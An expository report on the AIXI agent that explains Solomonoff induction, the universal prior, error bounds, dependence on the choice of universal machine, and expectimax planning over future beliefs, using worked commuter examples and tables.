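# AIXI: learning and planning as one Bayesian decision process

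## What AIXI is and which distinction it puts in question

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them by acting, and at every step picks the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. One equation defines what the agent does in every situation, but no computer can evaluate it exactly, so programs based on AIXI can only approximate it. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) recommends the model as a gold standard for practical general-purpose programs to aim at.

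Machine-learning engineers usually fit a system to data, which they call "training" or "learning", and then use it with its internal numbers fixed, which they call "inference". AIXI has no such phases. The same equation governs every action, and whatever AIXI finds out at one step enters the decision at the next. This suggests that the line between learning and inference may be an engineering convenience. Whether it is depends a good deal on what the words mean, because "inference" has two established meanings, one of which covers much of what engineers call learning.

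### The agent and its environment

The model divides the world into an agent and an environment, which take turns. At step k the agent performs an action aₖ and the environment returns a percept eₖ. A percept consists of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In chess, the agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step.

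Someone who has just moved to a new town has to get to work each morning. The actions are taking the bus, riding an old bicycle, and stopping at a repair shop to get the bicycle fixed. The observation is whatever the commuter sees on the way, and the reward is 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The history h is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π is a rule that gives the next action for any history, such as "take the bus unless it was late twice in a row". The environment is also a rule, which gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the current action. The letter μ stands for the true environment and ν for any candidate.

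Events can affect the environment long after they happen. A repair in March can still matter in May, and the formalism allows for this by treating the whole history as the agent's situation. The drawback, as Hutter (2000) points out in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, is that no situation ever occurs twice in the agent's life.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes. One tape carries actions from agent to environment, and the other carries percepts back. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent can learn about the environment only from its outputs. The model is symmetrical except for the reward, which Hutter says he includes because people will eventually be the environment and want to dictate what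 counts as good.

The agent's aim is to maximise value, which is expected total reward up to a last step m, the horizon. For a policy π in the environment μ, after a history h that ends just before step k, the value is

V(π; μ, h) = Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · μ(eₖ … eₘ | h, aₖ … aₘ)

The sum is over all percept sequences from step k to step m, with the actions given by π. The quantity Q is the same expectation with the first action fixed.

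Suppose the commuter knows that the bus gets to work on time with probability 0.6, the bicycle in its present state with probability 0.3, and a repaired bicycle with probability 0.95. A morning at the repair shop means arriving late. With two mornings left, taking the bus both times has value 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while repairing the bicycle and then riding it has value 0 + 0.95 = 0.95. With three mornings left, taking the bus every time has value 1.8, while one repair and two rides have value 1.9. The best action on the first morning therefore depends on the horizon, and a commuter who considered only that day's reward would never visit the shop.

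### Deciding in a known world and predicting in an unknown one

That calculation is part of sequential decision theory, whose standard equations go back to Richard Bellman's work of the 1950s. The theory describes how an agent should act when it already has the right probabilities. Hutter's December 2000 paper gives the example of backgammon, where the dice are random but everyone knows the odds. AIμ is Hutter's name for the agent that has the true μ and follows the policy with the highest value under it. By definition, no other policy has a higher expected reward in μ. With finitely many actions and percepts, a finite horizon and a computable μ, one could in principle compute each of the agent's moves. Hutter writes in his 2003 paper that there is "nothing remarkable" in this part.

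Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction has the opposite strengths. It takes a sequence of data from an unknown source and gives probabilities for what comes next, assuming only that some program could compute the source's own probabilities. Solomonoff later proved that the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones. The theory does not cover how to act. Hutter, in the course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the kind of problem it suits with a choice between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella causes 0.1 units of annoyance in sunshine and 0.3 in rain; the sunglasses cause none in sunshine and 1 unit in rain. If the probability of rain is p, the expected annoyance is 0.1 + 0.2p with the umbrella and p with the sunglasses, so the umbrella is the better choice whenever p is above one eighth. Because the choice does not affect tomorrow's weather, planning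 further ahead would not improve it, and the only difficulty is estimating p accurately.

The newcomer in the unfamiliar town has both problems at once. The newcomer doesn't know the odds, and each choice affects both what happens next and what data are available to learn from. A week on the bus, for example, yields no data about the bicycle. Hutter makes the same distinction in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the April 2000 report that first set out the model. It separates passive problems, such as sequence prediction and classification, which Solomonoff's theory covers, from active ones, such as game playing and optimisation, which can't be reduced to prediction alone.

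For active problems in unknown environments, researchers normally turn to reinforcement learning, which improves an agent's behaviour through trial, error and reward. Hutter complained in 2000 that the methods of the time were ad hoc or worked only in restricted domains, and that they had serious trouble with exploration versus exploitation, the choice between trying something new and sticking with what already works. His alternative, AIXI, is AIμ with the true environment μ replaced by a mixture ξ. This mixture is a weighted average of all computable environments, in which those with shorter descriptions start with more weight.

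Hutter's 2003 paper notes that a probability distribution over environments can mean either that the environment itself behaves randomly or that it is deterministic and the agent is unsure which environment it faces. The formula for value is the same in both cases, so replacing μ with ξ does not require a new one. In AIμ the probabilities are facts about the world, whereas ξ also expresses the agent's ignorance. AIXI therefore plans by ordinary decision theory, using the agent's beliefs as the probabilities.

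Hutter has changed how he describes whether the agent learns μ, though the equation has stayed essentially the same. In the December 2000 paper, he wrote that μ "will not be learned directly", since ξ takes its place. In the 2003 paper, he presented AIXI as an implicit "learning" algorithm, with quotation marks around the word. By 2012, he was naming universal learning as one of the agent's two key elements, along with stochastic planning.

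In his first papers on the agent, Hutter called it AIξ and argued for its optimality more than he proved it. In the December 2000 paper, he wrote that he expected the agent to be universally optimal and called this the main claim. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) gave a fuller treatment. The current textbook is Hutter, Quarel and Catt's *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which is about 500 pages long. Hutter and colleagues describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book, because it teaches the background more gently and adds two decades of later results, along with approximations that a reader can program.

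### Learning, planning, training and inference

People often run three distinctions together when they discuss AIXI: learning versus planning, training versus deployment, and learning versus inference.

Learning, in the broad sense, is any change in predictions or behaviour caused by data. Planning means using a model of the environment to work out which actions lead to high value. Either can occur without the other. A weather forecaster learns but has nothing to plan, while a backgammon player who knows the rules and the odds can plan without learning anything new about the game. Hutter's slides link the two with an economic example, in which an agent finds a model of the world economy, uses it to predict the stock market, decides between stocks and bonds, and trades. The process doesn't end with the trade, because trading in large quantities moves the market.

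In the usual practice, training comes before deployment. The model has adjustable numbers called parameters, which for a neural network are mostly weights on the connections between its units. During training, a program runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Engineers then fix the parameters and apply the model to new cases. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* includes in its definition of machine learning the assumption that these new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A commuter using this approach would study last year's bus records, write a rule on a card, and follow it all year whatever happens.

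The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also divide a system's life into a "building" phase before deployment and a "use" phase after it. A system can still change during the use phase, since the legal definition says that an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Machine-learning researchers already used the term "online" for a learner that keeps adjusting as data arrive, as opposed to "offline" or "batch". Hutter's slides classify the theory behind AIXI as online.

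The division between training and deployment is independent of the difference between learning and planning. A chess program with frozen parameters can search through thousands of positions before each move, which is planning during deployment. A forecasting model that its owners refit every night can keep learning for years and never plan. The claim that AIXI has no separate training phase is therefore different from the claim that it learns and plans in a single calculation.

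The contrast between learning and inference is hard to pin down because "inference" means different things in different fields. Engineers use it to mean running a trained model to get an output. For a language model, according to Google's glossary, that means generating a response to a prompt. *Word of the Week Inference and Confidence*, a note from Statistics.com, describes inference in this sense as the final phase, which excludes the earlier work of training, comparing and tuning models. This report calls it run-time inference. Statisticians use "inference" to mean working out what data imply about something unknown, such as how reliable the bus is. This report calls that statistical inference, and much of it is what an engineer would call learning.

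Gutmann (2025), in *Basics of Model-Based Learning*, a lecture course at the University of Edinburgh, shows how close inference in the statistical sense comes to learning. One way to learn from data is to pick the single best value for each unknown parameter and predict with that. If the bus has been on time on all three mornings so far, the best-fitting probability of punctuality is 1, and the commuter should never expect a late bus. The Bayesian way is to average the predictions of all possible values, weighted by how plausible each value is given the data (the posterior). If all values start out equally plausible, three punctual mornings give a probability of 4/5 that the bus will be on time on the fourth. Gutmann remarks that this approach "reduces learning to inference". For any Bayesian learner, whether AIXI or someone estimating the bias of a coin, learning is therefore inference in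 the statistical sense.

Legal language blurs the word "inference" further. The European definition describes an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". According to the law firm Reed Smith, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the guidelines call for a broad reading that covers mainly the use phase but also the building phase, even though the definition sounds like run-time inference.

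Claims about AIXI and about trained networks need different senses of the word:

| Claim | Distinction at stake | Sense of "inference" it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI learns by computing how plausible each environment is, given its history | Learning and inference | Statistical |
| AIXI weighs future reward and future learning in one calculation | Learning and planning | Neither; statistical inference only supplies the beliefs |
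| AIXI has no training phase followed by a phase of use | Training and deployment | Run-time |
| A trained network can learn from its input while its weights stay fixed | Learning and inference | Run-time |
| AI systems in general have no clean split between learning and inference | Learning and inference | Run-time; in the statistical sense it is true of Bayesian learners by definition |

The claim about trained networks also depends on what "learn" means. Google's glossary describes parameters as the things a model learns during training. Taking that as the definition of learning rules out learning with fixed weights, whatever experiments show. Under the broad definition, where learning is any change in predictions or behaviour that data cause, experiments can test whether a network with fixed weights learns.

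## How AIXI learns by updating over computable environments

Each percept changes the weights in AIXI's mixture ξ, raising the weights of environments that gave the percept a high probability and lowering the rest. Without actions, this is the method of prediction called Solomonoff induction. The starting weights depend on the length of each environment's description, for which the theory of computation provides an exact measure.

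### Measuring simplicity by program length

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed list of rules and an unlimited tape. In 1936 Alan Turing argued that such machines can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can imitate all the others. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines it as a machine that can be made to treat any further input exactly as a given machine T would, for every T, by first reading a particular string of bits. The string works like an interpreter for another programming language. Programs for the universal machine are strings of 0s and 1s, so their length is measured in bits.

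The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output x. A million 1s in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. For most sequences of a million coin flips, no program that prints the sequence is shorter than the sequence. The complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. No algorithm can compute K in general. One can keep finding shorter programs, but no general method can determine whether a still shorter one exists.

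The programs have to be prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025) illustrates this in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* with a code for four letters: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. A reader can decode 0111010110 from left to right as ADABC without any separators. Shorter code words rule out more strings. Once 0 stands for A, no other word can start with 0, which rules out half of all strings. A word of length l takes up a share of 2^(−l), and because the shares can't overlap, they add up to at most 1. In this code they add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. This rule, Kraft's inequality, also holds for infinitely many programs, and it is why 2^(−length) can serve as a starting probability.

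### The universal prior and the mixture

The universal prior gives each environment the weight w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of description halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present this prior as reconciling two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and the prior gives every computable environment a nonzero weight. William of Ockham advised preferring the simplest explanation, and the prior gives the simplest environments the largest weights.

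These weights give the mixture ξ an exact formula. If ν(h) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts in a history h when the agent takes the actions in h, then

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h)

with the sum over all environments. The actions enter as inputs, like the keys a player presses in a computer game, and ξ gives no probability to them.

The same mixture can also be derived by feeding a universal machine random bits from a fair coin and calculating the probability that its output starts with x. A program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l), so the total is the sum of 2^(−l) over the minimal programs whose output starts with x (those that would no longer produce x if someone cut bits off the end). This method doesn't assume a preference for simplicity, and every program is deterministic, but Rathmanner and Hutter report that the result agrees with the mixture up to a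 constant factor. Short programs dominate because random flips produce them more often. The uncertainty comes from mixing programs, just as someone who is 60% sure that a cat is behind the left door and a dog behind the right, and 40% sure of the reverse, makes an uncertain prediction from two certain hypotheses. Hutter defines AIXI by weighting each environment program by its length in this way, so the definition does not include K.

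Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another. The probabilities of the possible next bits then add up to less than 1, and a function that allows this shortfall is called a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that one can't remove these programs, because no procedure can determine which ones they are. One can read the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, or treat it as a defect and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. The choice matters mainly for how an agent values its future, and familiar environments such as a fair coin have no shortfall.

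### Updating the weights and averaging

A simple example has two environments that each produce one bit per step. In F every bit is a fair coin flip, and in G every bit is 1. If the shortest program for F on some machine has 3 bits and the shortest for G has 5, their prior weights are 2⁻³ and 2⁻⁵.

After a history h, Bayes' rule gives each environment the posterior weight

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

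This is the prior weight times the probability the environment gave to what has happened, divided by a number that is the same for all environments. Each further 1 halves the product for F and leaves the product for G unchanged. Between these two environments, the figures run as follows:

| 1s seen so far | Prior × probability, F | Prior × probability, G | Probability of G | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
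|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻³ | 2⁻⁵ | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 1 | 2⁻⁴ | 2⁻⁵ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2⁻⁵ | 2⁻⁵ | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻⁵ | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 2⁻⁷ | 2⁻⁵ | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻⁵ | 8/9 | 17/18 |

G starts with a quarter of F's weight, equals it after two punctual mornings, and has eight times F's weight after five. A single late bus would permanently reduce G's weight to zero, and the probability of a punctual bus would fall to 1/2. In the full mixture, other environments would then gain weight, such as one where the bus is on time nine mornings in ten.

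There are two ways to get the 17/18 in the last row. One is to update the weights and then average the predictions: 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. The other doesn't involve posterior weights at all. It takes the mixture's probability for six 1s and divides it by the mixture's probability for five: (2⁻⁹ + 2⁻⁵) / (2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁵) = 17/18. The answers agree for any history h, action a and percept e, because

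ξ(e | h, a) = ξ(h, a, e) / ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second factors each environment's probability for the longer history into its probability for h and its probability for the new percept given h. The last collects the terms that make up the posterior weight. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the same equivalence for predictors in general.

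AIXI therefore has no separate step in which it fits a model. Updating the weights is just one way to do a calculation that could also be done as a single division. Hutter points out that this kind of prediction skips the usual intermediate step of learning a model from the data. The agent also never chooses a single best environment. After five 1s, F still supplies a ninth of the prediction, and its share shrinks as the 1s continue but never reaches zero.

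The prior weights also count against explanations that only store the observed data. An environment whose program lists the observed bits fits the history perfectly, but the program has to contain those bits, so for complicated data its prior weight is tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter compare such hypotheses to the epicycles that Greek astronomers added to keep the planets on perfect circles.

### A fixed function of the history

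Hutter calls AIXI a theory "without adjustable parameters". AIXI computes the same function throughout its life, whereas training changes the function a neural network computes, so the same input can give different outputs before and after training. If the same history occurred twice, AIXI would take the same action both times (given a fixed rule for breaking ties). Only its input changes, because the history grows by one action and one percept at every step.

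Two commuters who reason this way can keep different records. One keeps a table of posterior weights and updates it every morning. The other keeps only a diary, and each morning starts from the prior and works through every entry. Their predictions are identical, because multiplying the probabilities one at a time gives the same product as multiplying them all at once. The table resembles a set of trained parameters, but everything in it can be worked out from the prior and the diary. AIXI's definition leaves open whether it has an internal state that learning modifies, since that depends on the implementation. AIXI can learn from every percept under the broad definition of learning, but it never learns if learning means adjusting parameters, as Google's glossary suggests.

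"Without adjustable parameters" is still slightly overstated, because somebody has to choose the universal machine, the possible actions and percepts, and the horizon before the agent's first step. Hutter acknowledges this and considers only the horizon a serious choice. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise lists a horizon, or some scheme for discounting later rewards, among AIXI's core assumptions. These choices affect which function AIXI is, but they don't change while the agent runs, so the function stays fixed.

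A better formula wouldn't make this function computable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. If some computable predictor eventually got every computable sequence right, we could build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never settles on the right answers for it. Any predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences must therefore be incomputable.

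### What the bound on prediction errors guarantees

Solomonoff's method has a guaranteed limit on its total error over an infinite future, which most learning methods lack. The guarantee holds because the mixture ξ is a sum with no negative terms, so it can never be smaller than any one of them. For the true environment μ, this means ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h).

In the bus example, G starts at 1/5 if the two prior weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If G is true, the mixture's probability for any run of 1s, however long, is at least 1/5. That probability is the product of the predictions in the table's last column, 3/5 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 5/6 and so on. An endless product of numbers below 1 can stay above 1/5 only if the numbers approach 1 quickly. The amounts by which the predictions fall short of 1, 2/5 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 and so on, add up to about 1.37. For deterministic environments, Rathmanner and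 Hutter give a general ceiling of ln(1/w) on this sum, which is about 1.61 here.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a version for every computable μ, including random ones:

Σₜ E[ Σ_b (ξ(b | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μ(b | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 + constant

Here b runs over the possible next symbols, and E is the average over sequences that μ might produce. The left side adds up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over all time, and the right side is finite. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the right side is about 69, ignoring the constant, so on average fewer than 7,000 steps can ever have a squared error above 0.01. For a computable sequence with no randomness, Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, bounds the number of wrong guesses at about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates the sequence, or roughly 1,400 for a 1,000-bit program.

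The theorem doesn't determine when the errors will happen. A bus could run on time for thirty years and then switch to a complicated new timetable, and the errors after the switch would still fit within the bound, because the new timetable adds to K(μ). Rathmanner and Hutter also describe a bound on future errors, which depends on how complex μ is given the data so far. In their example, a sequence repeats a single image with a complexity of about a million bits. The bound allows around a million errors at the start but very few once the image has appeared, since a short program can then copy it.

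Even after n 1s in a row, the next bit still has probability 2^(−K(n)) of being 0, up to a constant factor. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because "1s up to a million, then a 0" has a shorter program. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend a little extra caution at round numbers. They add that people rarely know exactly how many observations they have made, and that averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks at those numbers.

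The guarantee is also an average. Genewein and colleagues (2026) note in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that it doesn't limit the errors on each individual sequence, so an unlucky run of coin flips can mislead the predictor for a while. Nobody can calculate how many errors remain, because K is incomputable. The guarantee requires μ to be computable, but even if a coin's bias is an incomputable number, Solomonoff's predictor does nearly as well as any computable predictor of reasonable complexity, according to Rathmanner and Hutter.

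A more practical weakness is that the theorem covers only the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies predictors that only come close to it, measuring closeness by η, the extra prediction loss in bits on sequences the mixture generates. In a given environment, the total squared error of such a predictor can be as large as K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ), up to constant factors. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K(μ) is 30 bits, the second term is about a million. Li and Teng prove that errors on the scale of this bound can occur in infinitely many environments. Their example is a predictor that matches the mixture except after one very improbable opening, where it guesses at random for a long time. This flaw adds almost no loss on average, but the errors pile up in an environment that always begins with that opening. The extra error averaged over all environments by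 prior weight is at most η · ln 2, so an approximation can predict very well on average and still lack the guarantee that Solomonoff's theorem gives in each environment.

Hutter shows that the convergence argument carries over to AIXI, where the agent acts, by treating the actions as "pure spectators", but the result covers only the history that the agent's own actions bring about. For example, if a commuter always takes the bus, the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will learn to predict what would happen if they cycled.

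### How much the choice of machine matters

The length of the shortest program depends on the universal machine, much as the length of a text depends on its language. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one letter for each item gives all three 1/3, and neither code is clearly neutral.

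Any two universal machines can run each other's programs through an interpreter. If neither interpreter is longer than c bits, the two complexities of any string differ by at most c, a result called the invariance theorem. Changing the machine therefore adds at most c · ln 2 to Solomonoff's bound. Suppose that on another machine F still needs 3 bits but G needs 23 instead of 5. The two weights then become equal after twenty punctual mornings instead of two, one more for each extra bit. From there the predictions improve just as they did before.

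This is of little help to a commuter with only five mornings of data. By then, the probability of G is 8/9 on the original machine and 1 in 32,769 on the other. Genewein and colleagues concede that the constant can be large for short strings and can matter in practice. Sterkenburg adds that if one fixes the sequence first and chooses the machines afterwards, the gap between the sequence's complexities on the two machines can be arbitrarily large. For any two of these predictors, there are even sequences on which their predictions never converge, although a computable source has probability zero of producing one.

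Rathmanner and Hutter call the universal prior "completely objective". Sterkenburg disputes this, because choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of starting weights, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one choice. He also argues that the preference for short programs isn't what makes the method reliable, since convergence requires only that the true environment has some positive weight. The F and G calculation supports this, because G would eventually overtake F from any positive starting weight. The preference for short programs does speed up learning in environments that have short programs on the chosen machine, which is useful if that machine's short programs match the regularities of the actual world.

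A common reply is that differences between machines disappear as data accumulate. This holds for the ideal predictor, since a bad machine adds only a finite amount of error when the source is computable. But Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that people who rely on this reply can't also answer the complaint about incomputability by pointing to computable approximations, because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal. An agent whose predictions guide its actions is also less protected from a bad choice of machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that some universal priors keep AIXI from ever coming to act optimally.

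## How AIXI plans while counting its own future learning

The mixture ξ gives AIXI a probability for every percept that could follow each of its actions. AIXI must also choose an action, and its choice affects how much it will know later. Its equation accounts for this effect without a separate term for learning.

### The equation from the inside out

Hutter's 2012 overview fits the whole model on one line. At step k of a life that ends at step m, AIXI takes the action

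aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

U is the universal machine, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. "Arg max" gives the action that makes the expression to its right largest.

The line is easiest to read from the right-hand end. For one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from step 1 to step m, the last sum is over every program that would output exactly those percepts when given those actions. Steps 1 to k−1 are the agent's history, and steps k to m are one imagined future. A program counts only if it reproduces the percepts in both parts. Each such program q contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)), and the total is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence of percepts.

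Hutter leaves out the usual division by the probability of the past. The divisor is the same for every action the agent might take now, so it can't change which action is best.

The square bracket holds the rewards the agent would collect along the imagined future. Past rewards don't appear, because no choice can alter them.

The calculation works through the remaining row of alternating maxima and sums from right to left. For each possible history before the last percept, it averages over that percept. It then picks the best last action, averages over the percept before that, and so on back to the present. This procedure, called expectimax, resembles the minimax method that chess programs use to alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, but it averages over percepts instead of choosing a reply. In Hutter's description, the search runs through the agent's entire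 life "up to its death".

The order of the maxima and sums reflects what the agent will know at each step. The maximum over aₖ₊₁ is to the right of the sum over eₖ because the agent chooses aₖ₊₁ after seeing eₖ, and can choose a different action for each percept.

The tree of possibilities grows very quickly. With two actions and two percepts, looking ten steps ahead means comparing about a million branches. In his 2003 paper, Hutter has in mind an agent that receives something like video images, with roughly 2^65536 combinations of action and percept at every step, over a life of 2^32 steps.

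### The same plan, one step at a time

A recursive version shows more clearly where the learning comes in. Let V(h) be the value, under ξ, of acting in the best way from history h onwards, and let Q(h, a) be the value of taking action a first and acting in the best way after that. Then

Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V(hae)]

V(h) = maxₐ Q(h, a)

Here r is the reward contained in the percept e, hae is the history h followed by action a and percept e, and V is zero after step m. These are Bellman's equations from ordinary decision theory, with whole histories as the states and probabilities given by ξ. Expanding them recursively through step m recovers the single-line formula.

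The prediction ξ(e | h, a) is an average of the candidate environments' predictions, weighted by the agent's present posterior weights w(ν | h). One level further down the tree, V(hae) contains the predictions ξ(e′ | hae, a′), which are weighted by w(ν | hae), the beliefs the agent would hold if it took action a and saw e. Each branch of the plan therefore uses beliefs updated on the events of that branch. This requires no extra rule because each prediction is conditioned on everything that comes before it. In the one-line version, imagined percepts eliminate programs just as real ones do.

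Hutter gives a third version, which he shows to be equivalent, with almost no explicit updating. The agent considers every policy, such as "take the bus, and switch to the bicycle if the bus is late", and runs it against every program q that fits the history. It adds up the reward the policy would collect from each program, weighted by 2^(−ℓ(q)), and follows the policy with the highest total. Bayes' rule appears only in the removal of programs that don't fit the past. The "if" clauses in the policies specify how the agent will respond to what it learns later. When the last step m is fixed, the agent can redo the calculation every morning without finding a reason to depart from the plan it made on the first, but if the horizon moves as the agent ages, the new plan can differ from the old one.

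The idea of planning over one's own future beliefs is older than AIXI. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces it to dual control, a branch of control engineering in which Feldbaum published early work in 1961. An engineer controlling a machine with unknown properties can treat those properties as a hidden part of the machine's state. The problem then becomes planning under uncertainty, and a control signal can be worth sending partly for what it reveals about the machine.

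In 2002 Duff gave the idea a form that reinforcement-learning researchers still use, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Duff's planner isn't given the transition probabilities, so it counts how often each state has followed each combination of state and action. It then plans over "hyper-states" that combine the physical state with these counts. If the counts for a bus ride are four punctual arrivals and two late ones, the planner gives the next bus a 4/6 probability of being punctual. In the branch of the plan where that bus is punctual, it uses 5/7 for the one after. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that a solution to this enlarged planning problem is also an optimal policy for learning.

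AIXI's recursion has the same structure as Duff's. Hutter replaced the counts with the entire history, the finite-state processes with all computable environments, and the problem-specific prior with the universal prior. He compares AIXI to the Bayesian treatment of bandit problems, where a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. The exact solution, which uses numbers called Gittins indices, is widely regarded as optimal because it maximises expected reward under the gambler's prior. AIXI is defined to be Bayes-optimal in the same sense.

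### Two routes to work

Suppose the newcomer can walk to work along the main road or over a canal footbridge. Taking the main road (action S, for safe) always gets them there slightly late, for a reward of 0.6. Taking the footbridge (action R, for risky) always gives a reward of 1 in environment A, where the bridge is open every morning, and 0 in environment B, where it is permanently closed. Given the history so far, A has weight 0.45 and B has weight 0.55.

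With one morning left, R is worth 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0 = 0.45. S is worth 0.6, so the newcomer should take the main road.

With two mornings left, the first one can go in three ways:

| First action | Reward seen | Probability | Weight of A afterwards | Best second action | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | R, worth 1 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | S, worth 0.6 | 0.6 |
| S | 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 | S, worth 0.6 | 1.2 |

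Trying R first is therefore worth 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.90 + 0.33 = 1.23, and trying S first is worth 1.2. The newcomer should try the bridge, even though it is more likely closed than open and the main road has the higher expected reward that morning.

The policy version gives the same number without posterior weights. The policy "try R, then repeat it if it gave a reward and otherwise take S" yields a total reward of 2 in environment A and 0.6 in environment B, so its expected value is 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 1.23.

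To see how much the result depends on the weights, let A have weight p. Trying R first is then worth 2p + 0.6(1 − p), which exceeds 1.2 when 1.4p > 0.6, or p > 3/7 (about 0.43). With one morning left, p would have to exceed 3/5 for R to be the better choice. If p is between 3/7 and 3/5, the newcomer therefore tries R on the first of two mornings, though trying it for the first time on the last morning would be a mistake.

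The gap widens as the horizon grows. With n mornings left, R first is worth pn + 0.6(1 − p)(n − 1), S every morning is worth 0.6n, and the threshold works out at 3/(2n + 3):

| Mornings left | S every morning | R first, when p = 0.45 | Lowest weight of A at which R is worth trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 3/7 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2.01 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.47 | 3/23 (about 0.13) |
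| 100 | 60.00 | 77.67 | 3/203 (about 0.015) |

If the bridge is worth trying at all, the newcomer should try it on the first morning. Taking the main road first would teach them nothing about the bridge and leave one fewer morning to use what they learn from trying it.

The example also shows why the maxima and sums have to alternate. Someone who had to choose both actions in advance could do no better than S and S, for 1.2. Someone who knew at the start whether the bridge was open would earn 2 in environment A and 1.2 in environment B, which averages 1.56. The correct value, 1.23, lies between the two because the newcomer finds out after the first action and before the second. Even a Bayes-optimal agent loses the difference between 1.56 and 1.23 because it has to learn by trying.

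A Bayes-optimal plan is also guaranteed to be best only on average. If the bridge is closed, the newcomer ends up with 0.6, whereas two walks along the main road would have earned 1.2. Trying R was still right given the newcomer's weights, but someone who gave A a weight of 0.3 would have been equally right to stay on the main road.

### What the information is worth

The value of information is how much knowing something raises expected reward by improving choices. On the second morning, a newcomer who knows about the bridge can expect 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.78, and one who doesn't can expect 0.6. The first trial of R therefore adds 0.18 to expected reward on the second morning. It reduces expected reward on the first morning by 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15, so R is better by 0.03 overall.

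The 0.18 comes entirely from the possibility that the newcomer changes route. If the main road gave a reward of 1, nothing the newcomer learned about the bridge could improve on that, so the information would be worth nothing. Information gained on the last morning is also worthless, because no choices remain.

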